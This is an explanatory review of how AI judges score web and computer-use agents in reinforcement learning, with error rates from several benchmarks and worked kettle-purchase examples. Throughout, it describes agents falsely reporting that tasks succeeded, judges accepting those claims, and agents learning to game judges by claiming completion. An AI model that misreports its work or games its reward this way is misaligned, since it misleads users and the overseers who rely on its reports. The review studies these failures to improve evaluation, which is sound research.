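# False success signals from model judges in the training of web and computer-use agents

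## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

A web agent or computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a website, phone or computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, receives a reward that depends on the result, and is updated to make the actions from well-rewarded attempts more likely. For some tasks, developers can detect success with a programmatic check, which is code that inspects the state of the site or app afterwards, for instance by looking for a new row in a shop's table of orders. For most tasks on live websites, nobody has written such code, so developers give the record of the attempt to another model, called the judge, ask it whether the agent did what the task required, and use its verdict as the reward. The judge may be a language model, which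 reads text, or a vision-language model, which also takes images.

When a judge makes a mistake, the agent learns from the wrong reward exactly as it would from a correct one. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges in *OSReward* and counted about three wrongly accepted attempts for every wrongly rejected one. How a verdict enters the training update partly determines which of these mistakes become habits and which average out.

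### What a run records

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system for training a small agent on live websites. The agent has 13 tools, which let it click, hover, drag, type, press keys, scroll, wait, go to an address, go back, open, switch or close tabs, and finish. The finishing tool, "done", ends the attempt and delivers a final answer to the user. At each step the agent receives a screenshot, the page's address, a list of open tabs and a line of feedback on its previous action, such as a note that a scroll did not move the page. It writes out some reasoning and then one or more tool calls, which software executes in a real browser.

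A run is one attempt at a task, and researchers usually call its record a trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) writes a trajectory as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), … oₙ, where each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action and each r is the agent's stated reason for that action. An observation contains a screenshot and two text versions of the page, the DOM tree and the accessibility tree. The DOM tree is the browser's representation of the page's elements, and the accessibility tree is a simpler outline derived from the DOM tree.

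Suppose a user asks an agent to order a blue 1.7-litre kettle under $40 for delivery by Friday. In a good run, the agent searches a shop, filters by colour, opens a product page, confirms the capacity, price and delivery date, adds the kettle to the cart, checks out, and reports the order number. The record of the run might contain fifteen screenshots, fifteen passages of reasoning, a list of clicks and keystrokes, and the closing message.

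### Why most live tasks have no programmatic check

Checks are practical where researchers run the site themselves. WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, has 812 tasks. Each comes with a handwritten test case that verifies success (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*). For the kettle, such a test could query the shop's database for a new order with the right product, price and delivery date. Researchers cannot query a real shop's database, because it belongs to the company.

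Rule-based checks have other problems besides access. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, note that a check needs its own parser for each application and stops working when the application moves to a new version. Many goals also have more valid outcomes than a rule can list; a request to draw a picture has no limit on them. Comparing the agent's reply with a stored answer is of limited help because, as Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) note in *WebGym*, few task collections supply reference answers, and a task that asks for an action has no answer to store. Matching against a stored answer can also be too literal. Lù and colleagues describe a WebArena question about the national park closest to Maine's largest city, where the check rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it expected only the park's name.

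Live pages also change. The answer to a question about a company's chief executive changes when the company appoints someone new. In experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that rebuilds real websites as local copies, site changes had made 22% of the tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark out of date. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, which covers 136 live websites.

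People could read the records instead, but this takes many hours. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours of human work labelling 1,019 runs, with three annotators on each and a review of the disputed ones. Training one agent in Yang and colleagues' system typically takes 43,200 verdicts, which would require about 34,000 hours of human labelling at the same pace. Getting those verdicts from GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they used as a judge, cost about $545.

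Model judges appeared early for this reason. In *WebVoyager* (2024), He, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's response and the last few screenshots, and asked it to judge the run in place of human evaluators. A few months later, Pan and colleagues used such verdicts to choose which runs an agent should learn from. By the end of that year, *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (2024) described a model evaluator as a proxy for the true reward in training internet agents.

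### Four ways to fail at buying a kettle

Suppose the agent attempts the kettle task several times, and four of the runs go wrong:

- The agent puts the right kettle in the cart, stops there, and reports that it has completed the task.
- It orders a blue kettle that costs $36 and arrives on Thursday but holds 1.5 litres.
- It reads a price of $43.99 as $34.99, writes that the kettle is within budget, and buys it.
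- It reaches checkout, where the shop announces that the kettle is out of stock, and tells the user that the order has gone through.

All four runs share most of their steps with a good run and end with a confident message, so a careless reader could accept any of them. Lù and colleagues found a real case like the cart run, in which the item was a box of cereal and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

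A verdict can agree or disagree with what happened, which gives four cases.

| | Judge accepts the run | Judge rejects the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Run succeeded** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Run failed** | False success | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts. Sun and colleagues report "fail recall", the share of failed runs that the judge rejects, which equals 100% minus the false acceptance rate. A lenient judge has a high false acceptance rate compared with its false rejection rate. Precision is the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded.

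Precision depends on the agent as well as on the judge. For example, a judge might accept 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. If an agent succeeds in 30 runs out of 100, the judge accepts 27 successful runs and 14 failed ones, for a precision of 66%. If a weaker agent succeeds in only 10 out of 100, the same judge accepts 9 successful runs and 18 failed ones, and precision falls to 33%. An agent that is early in training or faces very hard tasks is in the weaker agent's position.

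Researchers use human reviewers' verdicts as the standard for whether an agent truly succeeded. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Sun and colleagues are stricter in one respect, because they count even a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it on the site. Reviewers also sometimes disagree with each other. When two experts in Lù and colleagues' project labelled the same runs, their verdicts on success matched 89.3% of the time. Some apparent judge errors therefore reflect disagreement over what the task required.

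### What the judge receives

A judge doesn't have to read the whole record, and designs differ widely in which parts they give it. WebJudge, in the table below, is the judge that accompanies Online-Mind2Web.

| Judge | Images | Text from the run |
|---|---|---|
| *WebVoyager* | Last several screenshots | Final answer |
| WebJudge | Screenshots it scores as most relevant | Actions |
| Lù and colleagues | Final screenshot, in one variant | Reasoning and actions; the final page's accessibility tree in another variant |
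| Yang and colleagues | Three recent screenshots | Actions, browser feedback, final answer |
| Sun and colleagues | Last five screenshots | Reasoning and actions |
| Rosset and colleagues | Most relevant screenshots for each criterion | Actions, final answer |

The choice of what evidence to give a judge limits which kettle failures it can catch. A final screenshot of the cart page, with the checkout button still unclicked, shows that the agent stopped early. A final screenshot may not reveal the 1.5-litre kettle, because a confirmation page often shows a short product name and no capacity, and the decisive evidence is on a product page from the middle of the run. In the run with the misread price, the agent's reasoning contains the wrong number, so a judge that relies on that text repeats the mistake. Rosset and colleagues explain that WebJudge leaves out the final answer because the agent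 may have invented what it claims there. They keep the answer but also score the run against a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a model writes from the task before it receives the run.

Giving the judge more of the run doesn't always help. When Wan and colleagues kept the decisive screenshot in the judge's input and added more screenshots from the same run, the verdicts got worse. Noise images of equal length did not cause this harm, which suggests that plausible but irrelevant pages distract the judge. Lù and colleagues found a possible sign of the same effect with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% with the accessibility tree added, but that gap is small and comes from a single model.

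### From verdict to reward

Yang and colleagues' system is an example of the full loop. Software takes a task from a pool of about 2,200 and has the current agent attempt it five times, each time in a separate browser. The runs differ because the model samples its output with some randomness. Fixed rules score unfinished runs before the judge is used. A run that reaches its step limit or never calls "done" gets 0, and one that fails through repeated malformed commands gets −1.

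The remaining runs go to the judge. Its instructions are to trust the screenshots over the action history where the two conflict, explain its reasoning, and then answer SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. A short program assigns a reward of 1 for SUCCESS and 0 for NOT SUCCESS or an unreadable answer. In one run, the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. It named a dentist 0.2 miles away, but the screenshots showed that the site had searched around Quincy, Washington, instead, and the judge rejected the run. The rewards are used to update the agent, which then produces the next batch of runs. The main training stage repeated this cycle 90 times.

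Rules applied before the judge filter out any run that doesn't end with a final answer written by the agent. The kettle run that stops at the cart and reports success therefore reaches the judge, while a run still comparing kettles at the step limit gets no reward and is never judged.

Wan and colleagues give each run a continuous score instead of a reward of 0 or 1, and add a term for the average quality of its steps. Bai and colleagues keep the binary reward but grant it only when the judge finds that the run meets every criterion in a rubric.

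### Copying accepted runs

The simplest use of a verdict is filtered imitation, also known as filtered behaviour cloning. Developers keep the runs that the judge accepts, discard the others, and train the agent to reproduce what it did. Bai and colleagues do this continuously on the agent's own fresh runs. Their objective is to maximise, on average over tasks and runs,

1[R = 1] × Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, task)

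Here π is the policy, which sets how likely the agent is to choose each action in a given situation, and the sum measures how likely the policy is to produce the actions in the run. The factor in front is 1 for an accepted run and 0 otherwise, so a rejected run has no effect on the policy and doesn't make the agent less likely to repeat those actions.

Under this rule, a false success does more harm than a false rejection. A false rejection wastes a good example, but training treats a false success as a real one, so the agent learns to repeat all of it, including the decision to stop at the cart. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure of a judge for this reason.

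Agents are often trained to imitate runs that a judge has selected before they begin reinforcement learning. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-4o judge to select 51,700 runs by a larger model for their agent to imitate, then used a GPT-4o judge again to supply rewards. A systematic error in that judge's verdicts could therefore affect both stages of training.

### Comparing runs on the same task

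Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, also learns from rejected runs. It scores each run against the other attempts at the same task. If run i earns reward Rᵢ, and the group has mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, the run's advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and it limits how far one update can move the policy. Yang and colleagues apply the same advantage to every step of a run. If the cart run has a positive advantage, the skilful search for the right kettle and the premature stop get equal credit.

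Suppose a group contains one genuine kettle purchase and the four failures above. An accurate judge gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the genuine purchase has an advantage of +2 and each failure has −0.5. If the judge also accepts the cart run, the mean rises to 0.4 and the standard deviation to about 0.49. The genuine purchase and the cart run then each have an advantage of about +1.2, and the other three failures have about −0.8. One wrong verdict therefore changes the advantage of all five runs. A single error like this has little effect among tens of thousands of runs, but the effect accumulates if the judge makes the same error whenever the agent stops at the cart.

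False rejections also have a larger effect here than in filtered imitation. If the judge rejects the genuine purchase and accepts the cart run, the update pushes the agent away from buying the kettle. When all five runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Yang and colleagues drop such groups, and Kar and colleagues likewise keep groups with mixed results. The agent therefore learns nothing from a task if the judge accepts every attempt. A lenient judge's errors harm training in groups where it accepts some failures and rejects others.

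Yang and colleagues trained the same starting model with both methods. Under filtered imitation, the agent's success rate on test tasks declined steadily and ended below 30%, while under GRPO it rose above 50%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from rejected runs, because the imitation version also kept a fixed batch of tasks and did not drop uniform groups. Filtered imitation does not always fail, since Bai and colleagues used it to raise an agent's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites absent from its training.

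## How often judges accept failed runs

Judges have accepted between about 1% and 60% of the web, desktop and phone runs that humans labeled as failures, in tests where researchers did not select the runs for difficulty. The rate varies with the judge's underlying model and instructions, and there is some evidence that it also varies with the agent.

### Error rates of 27 models

The broadest test is OSReward, for which Sun and colleagues collected new runs on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu machines. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, of which about 800 survived a check by other annotators, and agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted them. An automatic filter removed runs that persistent bot detection, network faults or frozen software had ruined, so the failures in the set are mostly the agents' own. Of the final 1,019 runs, 440 succeeded and 579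 failed. All 27 models judged them with the same prompt and the same evidence. Six of the results show the range:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted | Failed runs accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 19.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.2% | 82.5% | 12.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 7.8% | 22.7% |
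| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.5% |

Sun and colleagues describe 90% accuracy as a common working requirement for a training reward, and only three models came within a percentage point of it. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between accepting failed runs and rejecting successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more accurate than GPT-5.2 but accepts two and a half times as many failed runs. GPT-5.2 is one of a few strict judges, and its strictness also leads it to reject 27% of the successful runs. Most of the other models are lenient.

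Together, the judges made three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. This ratio slightly overstates the bias because the set contains more failures than successes. A judge with equal error rates on successes and failures would still make 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, so the pooled false acceptance rate is about 2.3 times the false rejection rate. Among the strongest judges, the ratio of counts falls to about two to one. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run that stopped short of the goal. This was the most common mistake of every judge tested.

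The hard set in the last column contains 284 of the runs. Human annotators at first disagreed on most of them, and 70% are failures. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best accuracy, 69.7%, which is what a judge would score by rejecting every run. The average judge scored 52%, and GPT-4o accepted more than four in five of the failures. Sun and colleagues picked these runs for their difficulty, so the rates show how judges perform when the record of a failure closely resembles that of a success, not how they perform on ordinary runs.

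Some of these errors are random. When Sun and colleagues reran a judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. Other errors recur across models. The strongest judges tend to fail on the same runs, and a majority vote among three of them was only about one point more accurate than the best one alone.

Price pushes developers towards the more lenient models. A single pass over the full set cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, and none of the 27 models that cost less than $3 scored above 57% on the hard set. Sun and colleagues then trained a small judge that scored 60.2% on the hard set and cost $1.36 for the full set. GPT-4o, which Kar and colleagues used for their judge, accepted 31% of the failures in OSReward. Their judge had a different prompt, so its rate may differ.

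Two smaller tests cover desktops and phones. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, contains 272 desktop runs by seven agents, of which 139 succeeded and 133 failed. The team tested judges using seven models and three prompts. Its best method accepted a run only when several differently prompted judges agreed, and reached 89.8% precision. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini with human verdicts on 128 runs in simulated iPhone apps. The verdicts matched on 89% of runs, slightly more than in OSReward. All 128 runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6. The overall match rate also does not distinguish failed runs the judge accepted from successful runs it rejected.

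### Judges designed for web agents

OSReward gives every model the same simple instructions. Rosset and colleagues instead compared three complete judging systems: the WebVoyager judge, WebJudge, and their own rubric-based judge, the Universal Verifier. Their benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, consists of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark, and outside annotators labelled the other 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web.

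| Judge | Model | False acceptance, WebTailBench | False rejection, WebTailBench | False acceptance, Online-Mind2Web | False rejection, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

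Replacing the model without changing the instructions made both older judges stricter. On the WebTailBench runs, the share of failures that the WebVoyager judge accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but its rejection rate for successes rose to 44%. GPT-5.2 was also strict in OSReward. A newer model can therefore make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other without becoming much better at telling success from failure.

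The low figures for the Universal Verifier probably understate somewhat how often it accepts failed runs. Its designer revised it over 32 rounds while measuring its agreement with the WebTailBench labels, so the 1% comes from data that shaped the design. The annotators of the Online-Mind2Web runs gave their final labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and its reasons. Measured against the labels they gave before seeing the verdict, false acceptance was also low, at 5%, but the verifier rejected 62% of the successful runs, compared with 35% under the final labels.

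Lenient judges also inflate published scores. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge accepted 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while the Universal Verifier accepted only 37.9% of the same runs. For a browser agent built on GPT-5, the two figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. Fara-7B's score also fell on Online-Mind2Web, from 32.2% to 15.8%.

Part of the gap arises because the stricter judge, the Universal Verifier, is also a model and rejects about a third of successful runs. If its error rates on the human-labelled runs also held on WebVoyager, a true success rate between 49% and 55% would produce its score of 37.9%. The benchmark's own figure would then be 20 to 26 points too high, compared with the 37 points that separate the two scores.

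### Programmatic checks err the other way

For AgentRewardBench, an earlier baseline from 2025, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks, and experts labelled each run. These benchmarks come with rule-based checks, so the labels can be used to test the checks as well as the judges. The most precise of the 12 model judges, a GPT-4o judge that read the final page's accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, but only 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images.

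The rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%. Recall is the share of successful runs that a judge or check accepts, so the rules missed 44% of the real successes. Success rates on WebArena show the two biases side by side:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
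| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge scored every agent too high and the rules scored every agent too low, by amounts that varied between agents. The judge added 19 points to Qwen2.5-VL's score but only 8 to GPT-4o's, so it ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

A programmatic check is therefore an imperfect standard for testing a judge. Sun and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with the own checks of three older benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the checks on about 90% of phone runs, slightly fewer web runs, and roughly three quarters of desktop runs. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the desktop gap to lenient judges, though some of the disagreements may come from errors in the checks.

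### How reliable the human labels are

The 89.3% agreement between Lù and colleagues' experts covers only one agent, GPT-4o, on one benchmark, WebArena. Agreement was lower in OSReward, where pairs of annotators gave the same first verdict 83.3% of the time and all three agreed on 75% of runs. Senior reviewers examined the remaining 282 runs together, and the project discarded 109 runs for quality problems. The reviewers later rechecked 373 candidates for the hard set and found that 18 labels, about 5%, were wrong. Agreement was also lower in Rosset and colleagues' Online-Mind2Web set, where the two annotators initially agreed on 79.6% of tasks.

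Annotators who agree with each other can still share the same mistakes. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team re-inspected 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled successful, and disputed 8 of them (27%). In one, the task was to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened an item with a phone screenshot. The 27% is only a rough indication of how many such labels are wrong, because a single expert applied the team's own guidelines to a small sample.

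Some evidence suggests that people make the same kind of mistake as model judges. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 verdicts on success, 31 of them from success to failure. In one of these cases, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly, and the annotator trusted the result until reading in the verifier's reasoning that the same list included a cheaper car. Annotators may have missed real failures the first time, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it included no explanations that the researchers knew to be wrong.

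If human labels are biased towards success, the false acceptance rates above are too low, because some of the runs that a judge seems to accept correctly are failures. Label errors of a few percent also make it hard to rank the top judges in OSReward, three of which score within 0.2 points of each other.

### From error rates to precision

Precision follows from the agent's success rate p, the share s of successful runs that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate f:

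precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

In OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of successful runs (s) and 11.1% of failed runs (f). About 43% of the runs in that set succeeded. Out of 1,000 such runs, the judge would accept 392 of the 430 successes and 63 of the 570 failures, for a precision of about 86%. If the agent succeeded in only 10% of its runs, the same judge would accept 91 of the 100 successes and 100 of the 900 failures. Precision would fall to about 48%, so more than half of the rewards would go to failed runs. With the same drop in success rate, GPT-4o's precision would fall from 70% to 26%.

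Rosset and colleagues' Online-Mind2Web runs are close to this second case, since the reported accuracies imply that only about one run in six succeeded. The Universal Verifier accepted only 8% of the failed runs, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, implies a precision of about 61%. The implied precision of the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o is about 22%. The 89.8% precision in *CUARewardBench* was measured on a set in which half of the runs succeeded, and it would be lower for a weaker agent.

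A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts, whereas one minus its precision is the share of accepted runs that failed. The best judge in AgentRewardBench had a precision of 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. By Rosset and colleagues' count, the experts had labelled 356 of the 1,302 runs successful, and at that success rate the judge's false acceptance rate works out at about 14%. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, calculated the rate separately for each agent and found values between 4.7% and 17.9%. Rosset and colleagues' paper confuses the two measures when it reports 8 disputed labels out of 30 as a false positive rate of 0.27. All 30 runs were labelled "successful", so the figure is one minus the precision of the labels.

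### Stronger agents and more convincing failures

The calculation for a 10% success rate assumes that the judge's error rates on the agents and tasks in OSReward also apply to a weaker agent or harder tasks, which may not be true. If the agent is failing because its tasks are like those in the hard set, Claude Opus 4.8's error rates on that set give a precision of about 20% instead of 48%. If the agent is failing because it is weak, precision could be higher than 48%, since a weak agent's failures may be easier to recognise.

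Li looked for this effect in AgentRewardBench by comparing how often judges accepted different agents' failures on the same task. All 15 evaluators released with the benchmark, including the rule-based checks, accepted failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than failed runs by the other agents, by 5.0 points on average. All 15 accepted failed runs by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, less often, by 6.7 points on average. But with only four agents, a link this strong between competence and false acceptance could easily arise by chance (p = 0.17).

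The strong evidence comes from programming. Li examined attempts by 35 coding agents to fix 250 real software issues. The agents shared the same simple software framework but used different models or settings. Three judges read each issue and the agent's proposed code change without running it, and the projects' own tests determined whether the change worked. The agents' success rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. Among failed attempts at the same issue, judges accepted those from the more capable half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. The correlation between an agent's success rate and the rate at which judges accepted its failed attempts averaged 0.82. Li later repeated the analysis on the same issues with eight agents from a different framework and found a correlation of 0.94.

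False acceptance was also high overall in these coding tests. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66% of failed changes, and GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model, accepted 40%. These rates are weak evidence about web judges, because web judges can see screenshots of what happened, while Li's judges had to predict whether unexecuted code would work.

The comparison covers different agents at one point in time, so it does not establish that a judge's false acceptance rate rises as one agent improves through training. The cause is also unclear. A strong agent's failures may be near misses, which look more like successes. If so, judges would probably also accept more failures on tasks that other agents solved. They did in the web runs, where false acceptance was 12.4% on tasks that no other agent had solved and at least 23% on the rest. In the coding data, judges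 accepted fewer failures on tasks that other agents had solved.

Rosset and colleagues' re-scoring appears to agree with Li's results. The WebVoyager judge had accepted 60% of the Fara-7B runs that the Universal Verifier rejected, and 72% of the rejected runs by the stronger GPT-5 agent. But a stronger agent also has more real successes that the Universal Verifier could reject by mistake, and these would raise the 72% even if the WebVoyager judge were equally lenient toward both agents.

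If false acceptance does rise during training, precision may not reveal it. Suppose an agent's success rate grows from 20% to 60% while the judge's false acceptance rate doubles from 20% to 40%, and the judge accepts 90% of successes throughout. Precision improves from 53% to 77% because there are many more successes to accept, but the judge still rewards 16 failed runs per 100 attempts, as many as before.

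## Accepting the agent's own claim that the task is done

An agent that has failed a task often still ends by writing that it succeeded. This claim is an example of a self-report, which is anything an agent writes about its own progress or completion, whether in its reasoning or its final answer. The most common judge error in OSReward was accepting a run that had stopped short of its goal. Sun and colleagues note that judges typically did so because the agent claimed to have finished.

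### Why a fluent account is persuasive

In the kettle run, the item turns out to be out of stock at checkout. An OSReward judge is given only the last five screenshots but all of the agent's text. In that text, the agent restates the user's request, describes each step as progress and finally reports that the order has gone through. A step that never happened leaves no screenshot to contradict the text. To mark the run as a failure, the judge has to find one line about stock on a crowded page or notice that no screenshot shows an order number.

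*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in text-only agents. The agent checks the customer's identity, lays out a plan and ends with a polished confirmation, even though the booking returned an error.

The problem is worst when the judge reads only the request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in the runs of tool-calling agents and compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from. When the fault left the reply unchanged, a reply-only judge flagged faulty runs no more often than clean ones. A better model could not have told them apart, because the input was the same for both. A judge told to check every step caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. However, the test used only two small models and artificial faults.

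Judges also accept false claims when the record contains evidence against them. Lù and colleagues describe a task in office software where the user wanted a search filter that included a particular ID. The agent tried several times and failed, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The judge repeated in its explanation that the agent had "successfully" applied the filter, and accepted the run. Lù and colleagues conclude that judges readily agree with an agent's reasoning even when it is wrong, and connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with views that others express.

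In one OSReward case, the task required the agent to run "git status", a command that lists changed files in a software project. Neither the command nor its output appears in the terminal, but the judge gave more weight to the agent's narration than to this evidence and marked the run as a success.

### Removing text and changing screenshots

Sun and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence matters by changing one part of the input at a time and judging the same runs again. They repeated the test with 12 judges.

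| Change to the judge's input | Average change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show the last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |

Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen moved each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend and by no more than the random variation between two readings of the same input. Removing all the text had a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's narrative than on the screen, and that this explains why the judges are lenient.

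The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A verdict is either right or wrong, so every changed verdict corrects an error or introduces one. When Sun and colleagues removed all the text, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, so about 15 verdicts in 100 went from right to wrong and about 8 from wrong to right. The text therefore helped judges about twice as often as it hurt them. By the same arithmetic, removing only the reasoning introduced about 7 errors per 100 verdicts and corrected about 5. Some of these changes are random, but the figures suggest that the reasoning misled judges almost as often as it helped them, and that most of the useful text was in the list of actions.

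These averages do not distinguish failed runs that a judge accepted from successful runs that it rejected, so they can't show that the text makes judges lenient. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence that changing the reasoning text alone can raise a judge's false acceptance rate. During training, the agent writes this text itself and can learn to claim completion more often if such claims earn rewards.

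The results also don't mean that judges ignore images. Each of the screenshot changes left the judge at least one image, and the last screenshot may contain most of what the others would add. Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o mini judge that saw only the agent's reasoning and actions, not the page. Its precision was 60.7%, and adding the final screenshot raised it slightly, to 64.5%. Both figures are much higher than the roughly 27% that a judge accepting runs at random would have had, since only about 27% of the runs in that benchmark were successful.

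Judges probably rely more on text in longer runs, because a fixed number of final screenshots covers a smaller part of the run. Sun and colleagues examined verdicts from eight judges on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with programmatic checks. The false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37% in runs of more than 16 steps. They attribute the rise to the last five screenshots no longer being enough to confirm that the agent had completed the task. Longer tasks may also be harder to judge for other reasons, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the checks.

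Warning the judge about false claims of success does not solve the problem. The OSReward prompt tells every judge that the history may contain such claims and that the agent's listed actions may not have taken effect, but most of the 27 judges were still lenient. The warning may have helped, but the judges were not also tested without it.

### Hiding the agent's words

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for training desktop and phone agents without human labels. Its judge, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the task and every screenshot from the run but none of the agent's responses, because these may claim success when the task has failed.

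The judge's instructions also focus on visible evidence. It must first describe what the screenshots should show if the agent has succeeded, then describe each screenshot, and only then score the final state. The prompt includes a worked example in which an agent has to back up emails to a Google Drive folder. The agent selects the emails and opens the save window, but no screenshot shows it saving them, so the correct score is 0. The system asks the judge the same question four times and rewards the run only if all four answers are positive.

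To test these choices, the ZeroGUI team labelled a sample of runs by hand and compared several versions of the judge. They then trained a separate agent with each version and measured each agent's success on tasks in a browser, an email program and a media player.

| What the judge receives | Precision | Successful runs accepted | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
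| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with repeated voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the agent's text. With the text, the judge recognised more of the real successes, but its precision fell by more than nine points. If the sample contained 47 successful runs, which fits the percentages, the judge accepted 29 successes and 25 failures without the text, and 35 successes and 44 failures with it. On those counts, adding the text led the judge to reward six more successes and 19 more failures.

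The agent trained with the more easily misled judge also did worse, but by only 1.6 points. In repeated evaluations on the full OSWorld benchmark, the scores of similar agents had a standard deviation of about one point, and this comparison covered only three applications. The larger gap between 24.0% and 27.2% also includes the effect of voting. So there is only weak evidence that hiding the text improved the agent, although the evidence that it improved the rewards is fairly clear.

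ZeroGUI and OSReward seem to disagree. By the counts above, adding the agent's text raised the number of wrong verdicts in ZeroGUI from 43 to 56, but removing it in OSReward made judges less accurate. One likely reason is that ZeroGUI's judge already had every screenshot, while OSReward's judges had only the last five and needed the text to learn what had happened earlier. The tasks also differed. ZeroGUI's test used desktop applications, whereas OSReward's loss of accuracy on websites was several times its average loss. A test that removed the text but showed a strong judge every screenshot would help to separate these explanations.

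Stronger judges may also reject more of an agent's false claims, even when they see its reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on AgentRewardBench and gave them up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step. GPT-5.6 reached a precision of 81.8%, compared with 69.8% for the best model judge in the original study, though the two tests may not cover the same runs.

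### Evidence that only the text contains

Hiding the text also removes evidence that screenshots cannot replace. An agent may type a date or a search phrase early in a run and then move to other pages, so the last few images no longer show what it entered. Sun and colleagues say this is why judges lost so much accuracy on websites when the text was hidden. The list of actions also shows whether an agent looked up a fact or supplied it from memory, which matters because they count an unverified answer as a failure.

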